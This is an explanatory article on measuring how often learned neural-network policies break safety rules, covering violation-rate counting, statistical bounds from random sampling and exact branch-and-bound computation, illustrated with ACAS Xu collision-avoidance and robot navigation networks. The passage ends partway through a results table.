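# Counting safety violations of learned policies instead of proving their absence

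## What does counting a policy's violations measure?

Counting safety violations measures how badly a learned policy breaks a safety rule, once an attempt to prove that it never does has failed. A policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what the system does. For example, a robot's policy might take in distance readings from a laser scanner and choose between driving forward and turning. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. They can't determine what a policy does in rare situations from a high average reward or by reading the network's weights.

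Researchers write a safety rule as a specification with two parts: an input region, which is the set of situations the rule covers, and a condition that the policy's outputs must meet everywhere in that region. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) uses one for a navigating robot with nine inputs. Seven inputs are laser readings between 0 and 1, where a low value means a close obstacle, and two give the heading and distance of the goal. The region is a box, which means it sets a range of values for each input. The middle reading lies between 0.15 and 0.18, its two neighbours between 0.15 and 0.2, the outer four between 0.95 and 1, and the goal inputs between 0.2 and 1. These ranges describe situations where something blocks the way ahead and the sides are clear. The network scores three actions and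 the robot takes the highest-scoring one, so the condition is that "forward" must not score highest.

A verifier is a program that takes a policy and a specification. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that the policy meets the specification at every point of the region or returns a counterexample, a single input on which the policy violates it. Most papers report a proof as UNSAT and a counterexample as SAT, because the program searches for an input that satisfies the opposite of the specification, and UNSAT means that none exists. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) uses the two words the other way round.

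The answer "unsafe" doesn't show how much of the region violates the rule. A policy that fails at one point and a policy that fails on nine tenths of the region get the same verdict, with one counterexample each. "Unsafe" is also the usual verdict when the rule is broad. Corsi and colleagues point out that a rule like "never turn right when an obstacle is close on the right" has to cover a great many situations, so its region is large, and trained policies rarely obey it everywhere. They introduced the violation rate for this case.

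### The violation rate

Write X for the input region, f for the policy, and V for the set of inputs x in X on which f(x) breaks the condition. Then:

violation rate = |V| / |X|

safe rate = |X without V| / |X| = 1 − violation rate

The bars mean the number of points if X is a finite grid, and the volume if the inputs vary continuously. A verifier's proof of safety implies a violation rate of 0. A rate of 0 is a slightly weaker guarantee than a proof, because a grid can miss violations between its points, and a violating set can be too thin to have any volume.

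*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) works through a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and one output, which the safety rule requires to be at least 0. The input (1, 0) produces −5, so a standard verifier returns "unsafe". To count the violations, the paper lays a grid over the square of possible inputs with a step of 0.01, which gives 101 values per input and 10,201 points in total. Its algorithm uses the verifier to check whether any point in the square breaks the rule and whether any point obeys it. If both are true, it cuts the square in half and repeats the checks on each half, until every piece is wholly safe or wholly unsafe. The unsafe pieces contain 8,951 points, so the violation rate is 8,951 / 10,201, or 87.7%, and the safe rate is 12.3%.

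The count of 8,951 depends as much on the grid as on the network. With a step of 0.001, the same square holds 1,002,001 points, and if the same share of them breaks the rule, the count rises to about 879,000 with no change in the policy. The ratio of violations to points hardly changes, because refining the grid can only change the result near the border between safe and unsafe inputs. A straight border crosses at most 199 of the 10,000 cells of the first grid, or about 2% of the area. On the finer grid, it crosses at most 1,999 of a million cells, or 0.2%. As the grid gets finer, the ratio therefore stabilizes while the count grows without limit. For this reason, researchers in this field mostly report a percentage, although they call the task "counting".

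### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes its early prototype. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers explored neural networks as a smaller replacement. They produced 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes, with one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (keep the present course) and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The lowest score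 marks the best action, the reverse of the robot example.

Katz and colleagues checked ten specifications. Property 2 covers a distant and much slower intruder, which is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flies at no more than 60 feet per second while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 or more. The angles can take any value. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score, because the option with the highest score is the worst of the five.

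Marzari and colleagues report that 34 of the 45 networks violate property 2. This understates the violation rate, because Katz and colleagues defined the property only for the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict", and all 34 belong to that group. Katz and colleagues themselves found violations in 35 of the 36. They also report that the violations were later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. A violation rate measures departures from the rule as written, not whether those departures are dangerous, and most of them seem not to have been dangerous in this benchmark.

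ACAS Xu also shows why a percentage is more useful than a raw count, which depends on the grid used. For one network, which follows a "weak left" advisory, Marzari and colleagues estimate a violation rate of at least 2.35% and translate this into at least 23,547 violating points at three decimal places. But 23,547 is 2.35% of 1,002,001, the number of points in a grid over two inputs, and the network has five. A grid over all five would have far more points, so the same percentage would give a far larger count.

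The approximate method still needs a reasonably fine grid of inputs. With inputs rounded to one decimal place, it could only place the violation rate within an interval about 65 percentage points wide. Rounding to three decimals narrowed the interval to 2.83 points, and rounding to five narrowed it only slightly more, to 2.2.

### What the count is for

The first use that Marzari and colleagues give for violation rates is choosing between models. Violation rates can rank policies that fail, whereas a verifier returns "unsafe" for all of them. In their later scaling paper, an exact method found violation rates of 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.2% for three ACAS Xu networks that all break property 2, so the worst network fails on about fifteen times as much of the region as the best. Three robot policies tested on the obstacle-ahead rule had rates of 20.88%, 25.62% and 27.98%.

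Ranking networks requires precise rates, though. The original paper's intervals for the 34 ACAS Xu networks average 2.83 percentage points in width. The highest lower limit (2.35%) is below the lowest upper limit (2.50%), so all the intervals overlap, and they alone don't show that any network is better than another. The exact rates separate at least three of the networks.

The violation count can also guide training, since a developer can try to reduce it from one round to the next, like an error rate. It also gives an estimate of the chance of error, but this use needs some care, and the next part discusses it.

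Other uses depend on knowing where the violations are as well as how many there are. With a map of the bad inputs, an engineer can build a shield, a mechanism that blocks the policy's action whenever the system enters a mapped area. The engineer can also add these inputs to the training data. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that such a map can direct the collection of new data towards risky situations and help engineers design manoeuvres that return the system to safety. Two policies with equal violation rates can therefore be very different to work with, because a single compact bad area is easier to shield than thousands of tiny, scattered ones.

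### A share of a region is not a chance of failure

The violation rate is the share of an input region where the policy breaks the rule. An operator usually wants to know the probability that a given decision in real use breaks the rule, or the probability that a complete run contains at least one violation. Papers often don't distinguish clearly between these quantities. Marzari and colleagues write that the rate can be read as the probability of violating the property, which is true for inputs drawn evenly from the region. In the toy network, ten such draws would give about nine violations, but inputs in real use are not spread evenly over the region.

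Suppose a robot's policy breaks the obstacle-ahead rule on 2% of the region's volume, and one decision in a hundred falls inside the region. If those decisions are spread evenly over the region, the chance of a violation per decision is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. Now suppose the robot tends to approach walls at angles where the policy breaks the rule, so that half of its decisions inside the region fall in the violating 2%. The chance per decision is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is 25 times higher, although the policy and its 2% violation rate haven't changed.

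The violation rate does not reflect which inputs a policy meets or how often, so it can be higher or lower than the probability of failure in real execution. Corsi and colleagues treat it as an overestimate, which is correct in both versions of the example because the robot seldom enters the region. But in a cluttered building where one decision in ten falls inside the region, and half of those fall in the bad part, the chance of failure per decision is 5% and the violation rate of 2% is an underestimate.

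If a run has 1,000 decisions and each one fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)^1000. That is 18% for p = 0.02% and 99.3% for p = 0.5%. A policy with a violation rate of 2% can have either chance, depending on where the robot's inputs fall.

That formula assumes independence for convenience. The survey by Marzari and colleagues stresses that each action a policy takes changes what the system observes next. Bad decisions can therefore come in clusters. The scaling paper by Marzari and colleagues shows a robot that usually reaches its target but, from one input found by verification, alternates between the same moves forever. Such an input might occupy a tiny part of the region and still account for most of the decisions in a run that reaches it. Conversely, a policy may pass the check at every step and still end in a collision, because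 small errors compound over a long run.

### Certain and statistical bounds

Any of these quantities may be given as a bound instead of an exact value. There are two kinds of bound, one of which is certain because it is proved. If a verifier has shown that 60% of a region is safe and 30% is unsafe, the violation rate lies between 30% and 40%, whatever the remaining 10% contains. The computing time needed to prove such a bound grows very fast with the size of the problem.

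A statistical bound relies on random draws and holds with a stated confidence level. At 99% confidence, if someone repeated the procedure many times with fresh draws, at least 99 in 100 of the bounds would be correct. The 2.35% quoted above is the lower end of such an interval, which runs to 5.22%. The remaining chance of error comes from the random draws, so it exists even if the policy is deterministic.

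A small experiment in the scaling paper by Marzari and colleagues compares random sampling with formal verification. They took a network with three inputs, drew a million random points from its input region and found no violations, which they reported as a rate of 0%. A verification method then found a rate of 0.00012%. They present this as a failure of sampling, and the 0% estimate was indeed wrong. But the result was unsurprising, because at that rate a million draws contain 1.2 violations on average and contain none about three times in ten. A statistical upper bound would have been better than the 0% estimate. If the rate were above roughly 0.00046%, the chance of finding no violations in a million draws would be less than 1%, so 0.00046% is the 99% upper bound, and the true rate lies below it. The draws still could not distinguish a policy that violates its rule on about one input in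 a million from a policy that never does.

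## How accurate is a violation rate estimated by random sampling?

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is to draw inputs at random from the input region, run the policy on each one and count how many outputs break the rule. If k of the n draws are violations, the estimate is k/n. The tester doesn't need to see the network's weights, so this also works on a policy that a vendor delivers as a sealed program. The estimate usually differs slightly from the true rate because the count varies from one set of draws to another. Several formulas give bounds on this error, and they differ a lot in how many samples they require.

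### Hoeffding's bound

Write p for the true violation rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

If the tester accepts a chance of error δ, the right-hand side must be at most δ. Solving for n gives the number of samples:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point at 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01. Then ln(200) is 5.298, and dividing it by 0.0002 gives 26,492, or about 26,500 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9% increases this only to about 38,000. Reducing the error takes many more samples because n grows with the square of 1/ε. An error of at most a tenth of a point at 99% confidence takes 2.65 million samples.

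The formula doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the policy. However many coordinates a draw has, it either violates the property or doesn't, so the count of violations behaves like the number of heads from a coin that lands heads with probability p. The number of points in a grid, by contrast, grows exponentially with the number of inputs. At the toy network's step of 0.01, a grid would need about 10.5 billion points for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and about 10^18 for the robot's nine. Sampling avoids this growth because it estimates only the size of the violating set, not its location.

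### The exact binomial interval

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every p, including 50%, where counts vary most from one set of draws to the next. Safety testers mostly deal with rates near zero, where counts vary much less. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, takes advantage of this by using the exact binomial probability of each count. Its upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer violations would have probability δ/2, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would. A tester who needs only an upper limit can use δ instead of δ/2.

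With 26,492 samples at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of one percentage point, however many violations are found. The exact margin is about 0.79 points if half the samples are violations and about 0.22 points if 2% are. If no samples are violations, the exact upper limit on the violation rate is 0.02%, compared with 1% from Hoeffding's inequality.

The exact margin is never wider than Hoeffding's. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026), a paper on robot motion planning, gives a short proof. Let a be the exact margin, the distance from the observed rate up to the exact upper limit. If the true rate equaled that limit, the chance of seeing so few violations would be δ, by definition. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same chance by exp(−2na²). So δ ≤ exp(−2na²), which rearranges to a ≤ √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), and the right-hand side is Hoeffding's one-sided margin.

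*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact limit to decide whether a customer should accept a vendor's policy. It counts whole runs, and a run fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. The policy passes if the upper limit on its failure probability is at most 5%. The paper's calculations for 90% confidence show how the number of runs needed grows with the number of failures. The last column adds the number of runs Hoeffding's bound would require for the same claim.

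| Failures seen | Observed failure rate | Runs needed, exact limit | Runs needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45 | 461 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 77 | 500 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 306 | 812 |
| 100 | 4.4% | 2,275 | 3,218 |

The closer the observed rate is to the threshold, the more runs it takes to show that the true rate is below it. One of the paper's simulated car policies failed in 4.6% of 10,000 runs and still didn't pass, because the upper limit on its true rate was 5.1%, which is above the threshold.

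Hoeffding's bound remains useful for planning a test before any data exist, and for averages of quantities that aren't yes or no. For such averages it can be very loose, because the margin scales with the range of values the quantity could take. In one environment, GS and colleagues measured an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs and obtained a guaranteed minimum of −273.54. A margin of 300 with that many runs implies an assumed reward range of about 20,000.

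Many textbooks teach another method, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error from the observed rate, but it works badly for small rates. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 samples, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 samples, finding exactly one violation produces an interval that ends just below 0.5%, and this happens about 15% of the time. If the test finds no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%.

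Brown and colleagues don't recommend the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval either. For small samples they prefer two others, including Wilson's. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) gives the usual objection that exact intervals are wide and often contain the truth noticeably more often than their stated level. But they never contain it less often, which seems worth the extra width in safety testing. A good policy's violation rate is very close to 0, and Brown and colleagues report that the coverage of Wilson's interval dips when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. The difference in width can be small. For ten trials without a success, *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests automatically generated robot policies, gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to 28%, while the exact interval is 0 to 31%.

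### When the test finds no violations

If the violation rate is p, one random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test therefore rules out every rate for which (1 − p)^n is at most δ. The upper limit is the rate at which the two are equal:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence, the limit is about 3/n, because ln(20) is 2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

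To show that a violation rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,995 samples with no violations (ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2, rounded up). Hoeffding's one-sided bound would require about 1.5 million samples. A test designed to tolerate one violation needs about 4,740 samples for the same claim. The number of samples needed rises quickly for rates far below 0.1%.

Adding several such limits together gives an overly pessimistic total. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three values compounds the pessimism beyond the intended 5%. If a policy has ten safety rules, each tested on its own 2,995 samples with no violations, each limit is 0.1% and the ten add up to 1%. But if the ten true rates added up to just 0.1%, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no violations in all 29,950 samples. The data therefore support a limit of 0.1%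 on the sum, not 1%.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

Papers on neural-network verification often cite a 1942 theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks instead of the rule of three. If n values are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 − R^n, at least a fraction R of all further values will be no smaller than the smallest draw. This fails only if all n draws landed in the top fraction R of the distribution, which has probability R^n.

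*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem by adding a final layer to the network whose single output is negative exactly when the policy breaks the rule. If the smallest of n sampled outputs isn't negative, at least a fraction R of the region is safe with confidence 1 − R^n. Substituting 1 − p for R and δ for R^n gives the zero-violation formula, so for a test that finds no violations, the theorem gives the same guarantee from the same number of samples.

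In their toy example, they sample two points from a region, find both safe and call the region "completely safe". At 95% confidence, two safe samples show only that at least √0.05 (22%) of the region is safe. Real applications use far more samples, but "safe" still means that at least a fraction R of the region is safe.

### What a confidence level means

A 95% confidence level means that at least 95% of repeated tests would give a correct limit. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that a policy which passes the test has a violation rate below the limit.

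Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies on 2,995 random samples each and certifies those with no observed violations as having a violation rate below 0.1%. Ten of the policies never break the rule, and the other 990 have rates just above 0.1%. All ten good policies pass. Each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing, so about 50 of them pass too. About five in six certificates are therefore wrong, even though the test meets its guarantee that a bad policy has at most a 5% chance of passing.

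In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) present a method that selects recorded robot runs as training data and certifies that at most a quarter of the selection is unsafe. Their δ limits the probability that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong. They note that when certificates are rare, the share of issued certificates that are wrong can exceed δ.

To give a probability for a particular policy's violation rate, the tester must first choose a prior, which states how likely each rate was before testing. The choice matters most when the test finds no violations. After n samples without a violation, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n under a uniform prior and about 1.9/n under the Jeffreys prior, though both are standard priors that are supposed to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using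 all the available information in the prior instead, because conservative limits can backfire when used in a later decision.

### Conditions for the bounds

These guarantees hold only if the draws are independent and come from a known distribution, the policy doesn't change during testing, and the results don't influence how many draws the tester makes.

Independence is easy to achieve when a computer generates the inputs, but harder with physical robots. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Simulated benchmarks can have a similar problem. LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, comes with 50 standard starting states per task. In one experiment, *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) ran 20 of these states with three random seeds each, for 60 runs per task and condition.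 Reusing states works well for comparing conditions, but it would be a poor basis for the rule of three. If the starting state alone decided the outcome, 60 clean runs would give only as much information as 20, and the upper limit would be 14% instead of 5%. Even that limit assumes the 20 states are a random sample from a wider set.

A bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled, which may differ from the inputs the policy receives in use. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by including in its certificate a measure over the inputs, the maximum share of the certified region that can violate safety under that measure, and a confidence level.

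Any change to the policy makes the old samples invalid as a test, so a developer who finds a violation and retrains the policy has to start the count again. GS and colleagues froze each policy after training and before testing. They trained only one policy per algorithm, from a single random seed, so their limits apply to those networks and not to the algorithms that produced them.

The stopping rule matters because a developer without one can keep testing until the result looks good. If a developer plans 2,995 draws and starts over whenever a violation appears, a policy with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing each attempt and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Adding samples without starting over doesn't solve the problem. If someone recomputes the ordinary upper limit after every draw and continues long enough, it will fall below the true rate at some point, whatever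 the confidence level. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn robotics researchers against a common version of this, in which an evaluator who gets an unclear result from a fixed number of trials adds more trials and repeats the test.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

The same problem arises when a developer tests many policies once and keeps the best. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true violation rate of 0.3%, and the developer tests each on 1,000 random inputs. A given candidate shows no violations with probability 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The developer would choose that candidate, although it is no better than the other 19. Its 95% upper limit would be 0.299%, just below its true rate, so a limit that should be wrong at most 5% of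 the time is wrong about 64% of the time when the developer selects this way.

The remedy that takes the least work is to test the chosen policy again on fresh samples, which the earlier selection can't have influenced. A policy with a violation rate of 0.3% has only a 5% chance of getting through another 1,000 samples without a violation.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, measured how much drawing new samples reduces the error. They look for boxes of inputs on which a network always gives a chosen output. They label random samples, train decision trees on them and keep the boxes in which every sample had the right label. Many of these boxes appear error-free only because they contain few samples. On two control tasks, LunarLander and DubinsRejoin, the network gave a different output in about 3.5% of the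 volume of the returned boxes. This fell to 0.3% when the method drew new samples in each box and discarded the boxes with any error. On a third task, CartPole, the error fell from 0.39% to 0.3%.

The target was an error of at most 0.5% with 99.9% confidence, which takes 1,379 clean samples per box. The retest has two gaps. A box that already contains that many training samples is not retested, so the samples used to select it also serve as its test. The 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately, so if 1,000 candidate boxes all had error rates just above the target, about one would pass the retest. These gaps seem to have done little harm in these experiments, since the measured errors stayed below 0.5%.

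Another remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of tests so that the chance of any limit being wrong stays at or below δ. For the 20 candidates, each test then runs at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%, and the upper limit after 1,000 clean samples rises from 0.3% to 0.6%. Keeping the limit at 0.3% takes about 2,000 samples per candidate. This number grows slowly with more candidates because it depends on the logarithm of δ, so 1,000 candidates would need about 3,300 samples each.

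GS and colleagues apply this correction because they test every policy under nine combinations of sensor and motor noise. On a simulated walking robot, one policy never exceeded the safety budget in 10,000 noise-free runs. The upper limit on its violation rate was 0.04%, roughly twice the uncorrected limit.

The need is greater when a robot uses many bounds to make its own choices. *Which Configuration Can Do the Job?* (2026) studies modular robots that split and merge, choosing a configuration by comparing guaranteed capabilities. They make hundreds of these choices in each episode. If each bound were right 90% of the time, at least one in the episode would almost certainly be too high, and a robot picking the best-looking configuration would favour those with inflated bounds. The paper therefore sets a 10% limit on the chance that any bound in an episode is too high.

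Haroon and Fleming test candidate thresholds in a fixed order so that they don't have to divide δ among them. They list the candidates before drawing the test sample, test each at the full δ, and stop at the first one that fails. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The disadvantage is that an early failure ends the search even if later candidates would have passed.

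### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one computed after each sample. With the stated confidence, all of them contain the true rate, so a tester can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

The tester can treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose they want to rule out violation rates of 0.1% or more. They start with one unit of imaginary money and bet that each draw will be clean, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 0.1%. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the bets make no profit on average, and a theorem by Jean Ville shows that the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units and conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

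With larger bets, the tester needs fewer clean draws but loses more at each violation. If the tester stakes everything on each draw, the money reaches 20 units after 2,995 clean draws, the same number as in the fixed-size test, but a single violation leaves them with nothing. If they stake half, they need 5,987 clean draws, but a violation only halves the money, and about 1,400 more clean draws recover the loss. To get a full interval, the tester runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates for which the money hasn't yet reached 20 units.

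Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use this idea to compare two robot policies. After each pair of trials, they multiply the money by 1 + ξ(new score − old score), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that they set from earlier trials only. If the new policy isn't better, the money doesn't grow on average. On data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated trials, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests.

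### Small samples in robot testing

Robotics researchers have adopted these methods mainly because trials on physical robots are scarce. Someone has to reset the scene for each trial, so a typical evaluation has only 10 to 60. These evaluations usually measure task success rather than obedience to a safety rule, but the mathematics is the same with failures in place of violations. *Physical AI* notes that 20 successes in 20 trials give a 95% lower limit of only 83.2% on the success rate, so the failure rate could still be almost 17%. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

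*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists Hoeffding's bound and newer betting-based methods as ways to get valid intervals from a small number of real trials. Ranking several policies is harder because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of policies. Ten policies, for example, make 45 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving each pair a share of the total allowed error. Once a pair is decided, its share passes to the undecided pairs under rules fixed before the first trial. Combined with betting-based methods that allow stopping at any time, this approach needed up to 50% fewer physical trials than earlier methods with the same guarantee.

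## Can the violation rate be computed or bounded with certainty?

A program can find a violation rate without sampling error by dividing the input region into pieces and proving each piece wholly safe or wholly unsafe, but this takes hours or days for many networks. A program that stops early can still report a proven range for the rate, which is often more useful than waiting for the exact figure.

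### The exact count

The algorithm that Marzari and colleagues used on the toy network runs an ordinary verifier up to twice on each piece, first to look for a point that violates the rule and then for one that obeys it. A piece that contains both is mixed, and the algorithm cuts it in half. The verifier has to be complete, meaning it always reaches the right answer eventually. An incomplete verifier sometimes reports a possible violation where there is none, which can make the count too high.

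Suppose a policy has two inputs between 0 and 1 and breaks its rule whenever they add up to less than 0.5. The violations form a triangle that covers 12.5% of the square. The algorithm finds that the square is mixed and cuts it into left and right halves, with points on a cut belonging to the piece above or to the right of it. The right half is wholly safe. The left half is mixed, and cutting it gives a safe upper piece and a mixed lower piece, which is a square with sides of 0.5. Two more rounds of cuts divide that square into four smaller ones, one wholly unsafe, one wholly safe and two mixed. Each mixed square then divides into one unsafe, one safe and two mixed squares.

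This process ends when the inputs lie on a grid, because the pieces eventually shrink to single points. With continuous inputs it would never end, because no finite set of boxes exactly fills a triangle. An "exact" rate is therefore exact only for a given grid spacing.

Marzari and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. It took between 196 and 234 minutes on each network with two inputs. It did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five or ten inputs, and it also failed to finish on the ACAS Xu networks. Finding a single violation is far quicker, and a leading verifier did so in about 8 seconds on each of three ACAS Xu networks.

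With two inputs, even brute force would be faster than the algorithm. At the paper's usual step of 0.001, two inputs make about a million grid points, and an ordinary computer can run such a small network on all of them in seconds. Brute force becomes impractical as inputs are added. Five inputs make about 10^15 points, which would take almost 12 days at a billion network runs per second. The algorithm is meant for these larger cases, because one proof can cover a piece of the input space that contains billions of points, but its basic form was too slow for them as well.

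### Why counting is hard

Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violations on a grid is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp-P-complete"). The class NP contains yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, such as whether a logical formula can be made true. #P contains the matching counting problems, such as how many ways there are to make the formula true. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in #P, and nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them. A fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P.

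Violation counting belongs to #P because checking a proposed violation only takes one run of the network. To show that it is also as hard as anything in #P, the proof turns logical formulas into networks. It starts from formulas like this one:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or B or C)

Each bracket is a clause with three terms, and an assignment makes the formula true if every clause has at least one true term. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Three building blocks, which the authors took from an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, do the rest:

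- "Not A" becomes 1 − A.
- A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which is 1 if any term is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The max(0, …) part is a ReLU, the standard neuron in these networks.
- The output is the sum of the clause values.

With two clauses, the output is 2 exactly when the formula is true. The safety rule is that the output must not be 2, so the violations are exactly the formula's solutions. In the example, the first clause fails only when A and B are false and C is true, and the second fails only when A is true and B and C are false. The other six of the eight assignments are solutions, so the network's violation rate is 6/8, or 75%. A fast way to compute violation rates would therefore also be a fast way to count the solutions of any such formula, and counting them is known to be #P-complete.

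The proof allows only the inputs 0 and 1. If it allowed fractions, setting all three inputs to 0.5 would also give an output of 2, and this violation would not match any solution.

The result is about the hardest networks of a given size, so it doesn't rule out fast counting on the networks engineers train. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) makes this point before presenting a faster method.

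### Cheaper checks on each piece

The exact count is slow partly because it runs a full verifier on every piece. In their later scaling paper, Marzari and colleagues replaced the verifier with a quick calculation that gives limits on the network's output over a piece. A piece is settled if those limits lie entirely on one side of the safety condition; otherwise, the program splits it.

The simplest such calculation is interval arithmetic, which passes a range of values through the network layer by layer. It is fast, but it ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both carry the input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −1 and 1. Splitting the range of x in half and bounding the output on each half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. A program that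 keeps the formula x − x gets 0 without any splitting.

Keeping formulas gets harder at a ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) and so bends at zero. If z can lie anywhere between −3 and 2, no single straight line describes the output. But the output always lies between the lines 0.4z and 0.4z + 1.2, so the program can carry these two formulas forward. This technique is called symbolic linear relaxation. The resulting tool, ProVe_SLR, also uses a graphics card to check many pieces at once.

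ProVe_SLR took between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes to compute the exact rate for each of the three ACAS Xu networks mentioned earlier. It took between 3 and 4.5 hours for the robot policies with nine inputs, and 5 hours 41 minutes for one with 13 inputs. Without the improvements, the exact count didn't finish within 24 hours on any of these networks.

The robot policies were faster to analyze than ACAS Xu despite having more inputs, likely in part because they are smaller. The nine-input policies have 32 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Their input region is also narrow, with seven of the nine inputs varying by at most 0.05.

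### Bounds that tighten over time

ProVe_SLR reports its result only at the end. Boetius and colleagues use the same kind of splitting, known as branch and bound, but their program keeps lower and upper bounds on the violation rate throughout, starting at 0% and 100%. In each round, the program takes the undecided boxes with the largest probability and calculates limits on the network's output over each one. If the limits prove a box wholly unsafe, the program adds the box's share of the region to the lower bound. If they prove it wholly safe, the program subtracts its share from the upper bound. It then splits each remaining box in two for the next round.

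In the triangle example, after dividing the lower-left square into four, the algorithm has proved 6.25% of the region unsafe and 81.25% safe, so the violation rate lies between 6.25% and 18.75%. Another round of splitting narrows the range to between 9.4% and 15.6%, and the true rate is 12.5%.

These bounds are valid whenever the program stops, because they hold no matter what the undecided boxes contain. If the output limits for a box are loose, the box stays undecided, but it can't end up in the wrong group. An operator who only needs to know whether the rate is below 3% can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 3%.

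Boetius and colleagues also prove that the two bounds eventually meet if the border between safe and unsafe inputs has zero probability and the program skips no box or input forever. The splitting rule that worked best in their experiments doesn't guarantee this, because it picks whichever input looks most useful to split and might never pick some of them. They found that regularly splitting the longest side instead restores the guarantee and slows the program only a little. The bounds are valid with any splitting rule.

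In practice, the certainty is incomplete because the method doesn't account for rounding errors when a computer adds up probabilities, although it could be extended to do so.

The table gives their results for property 2 on the same three ACAS Xu networks, next to the exact rates from ProVe_SLR.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
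|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
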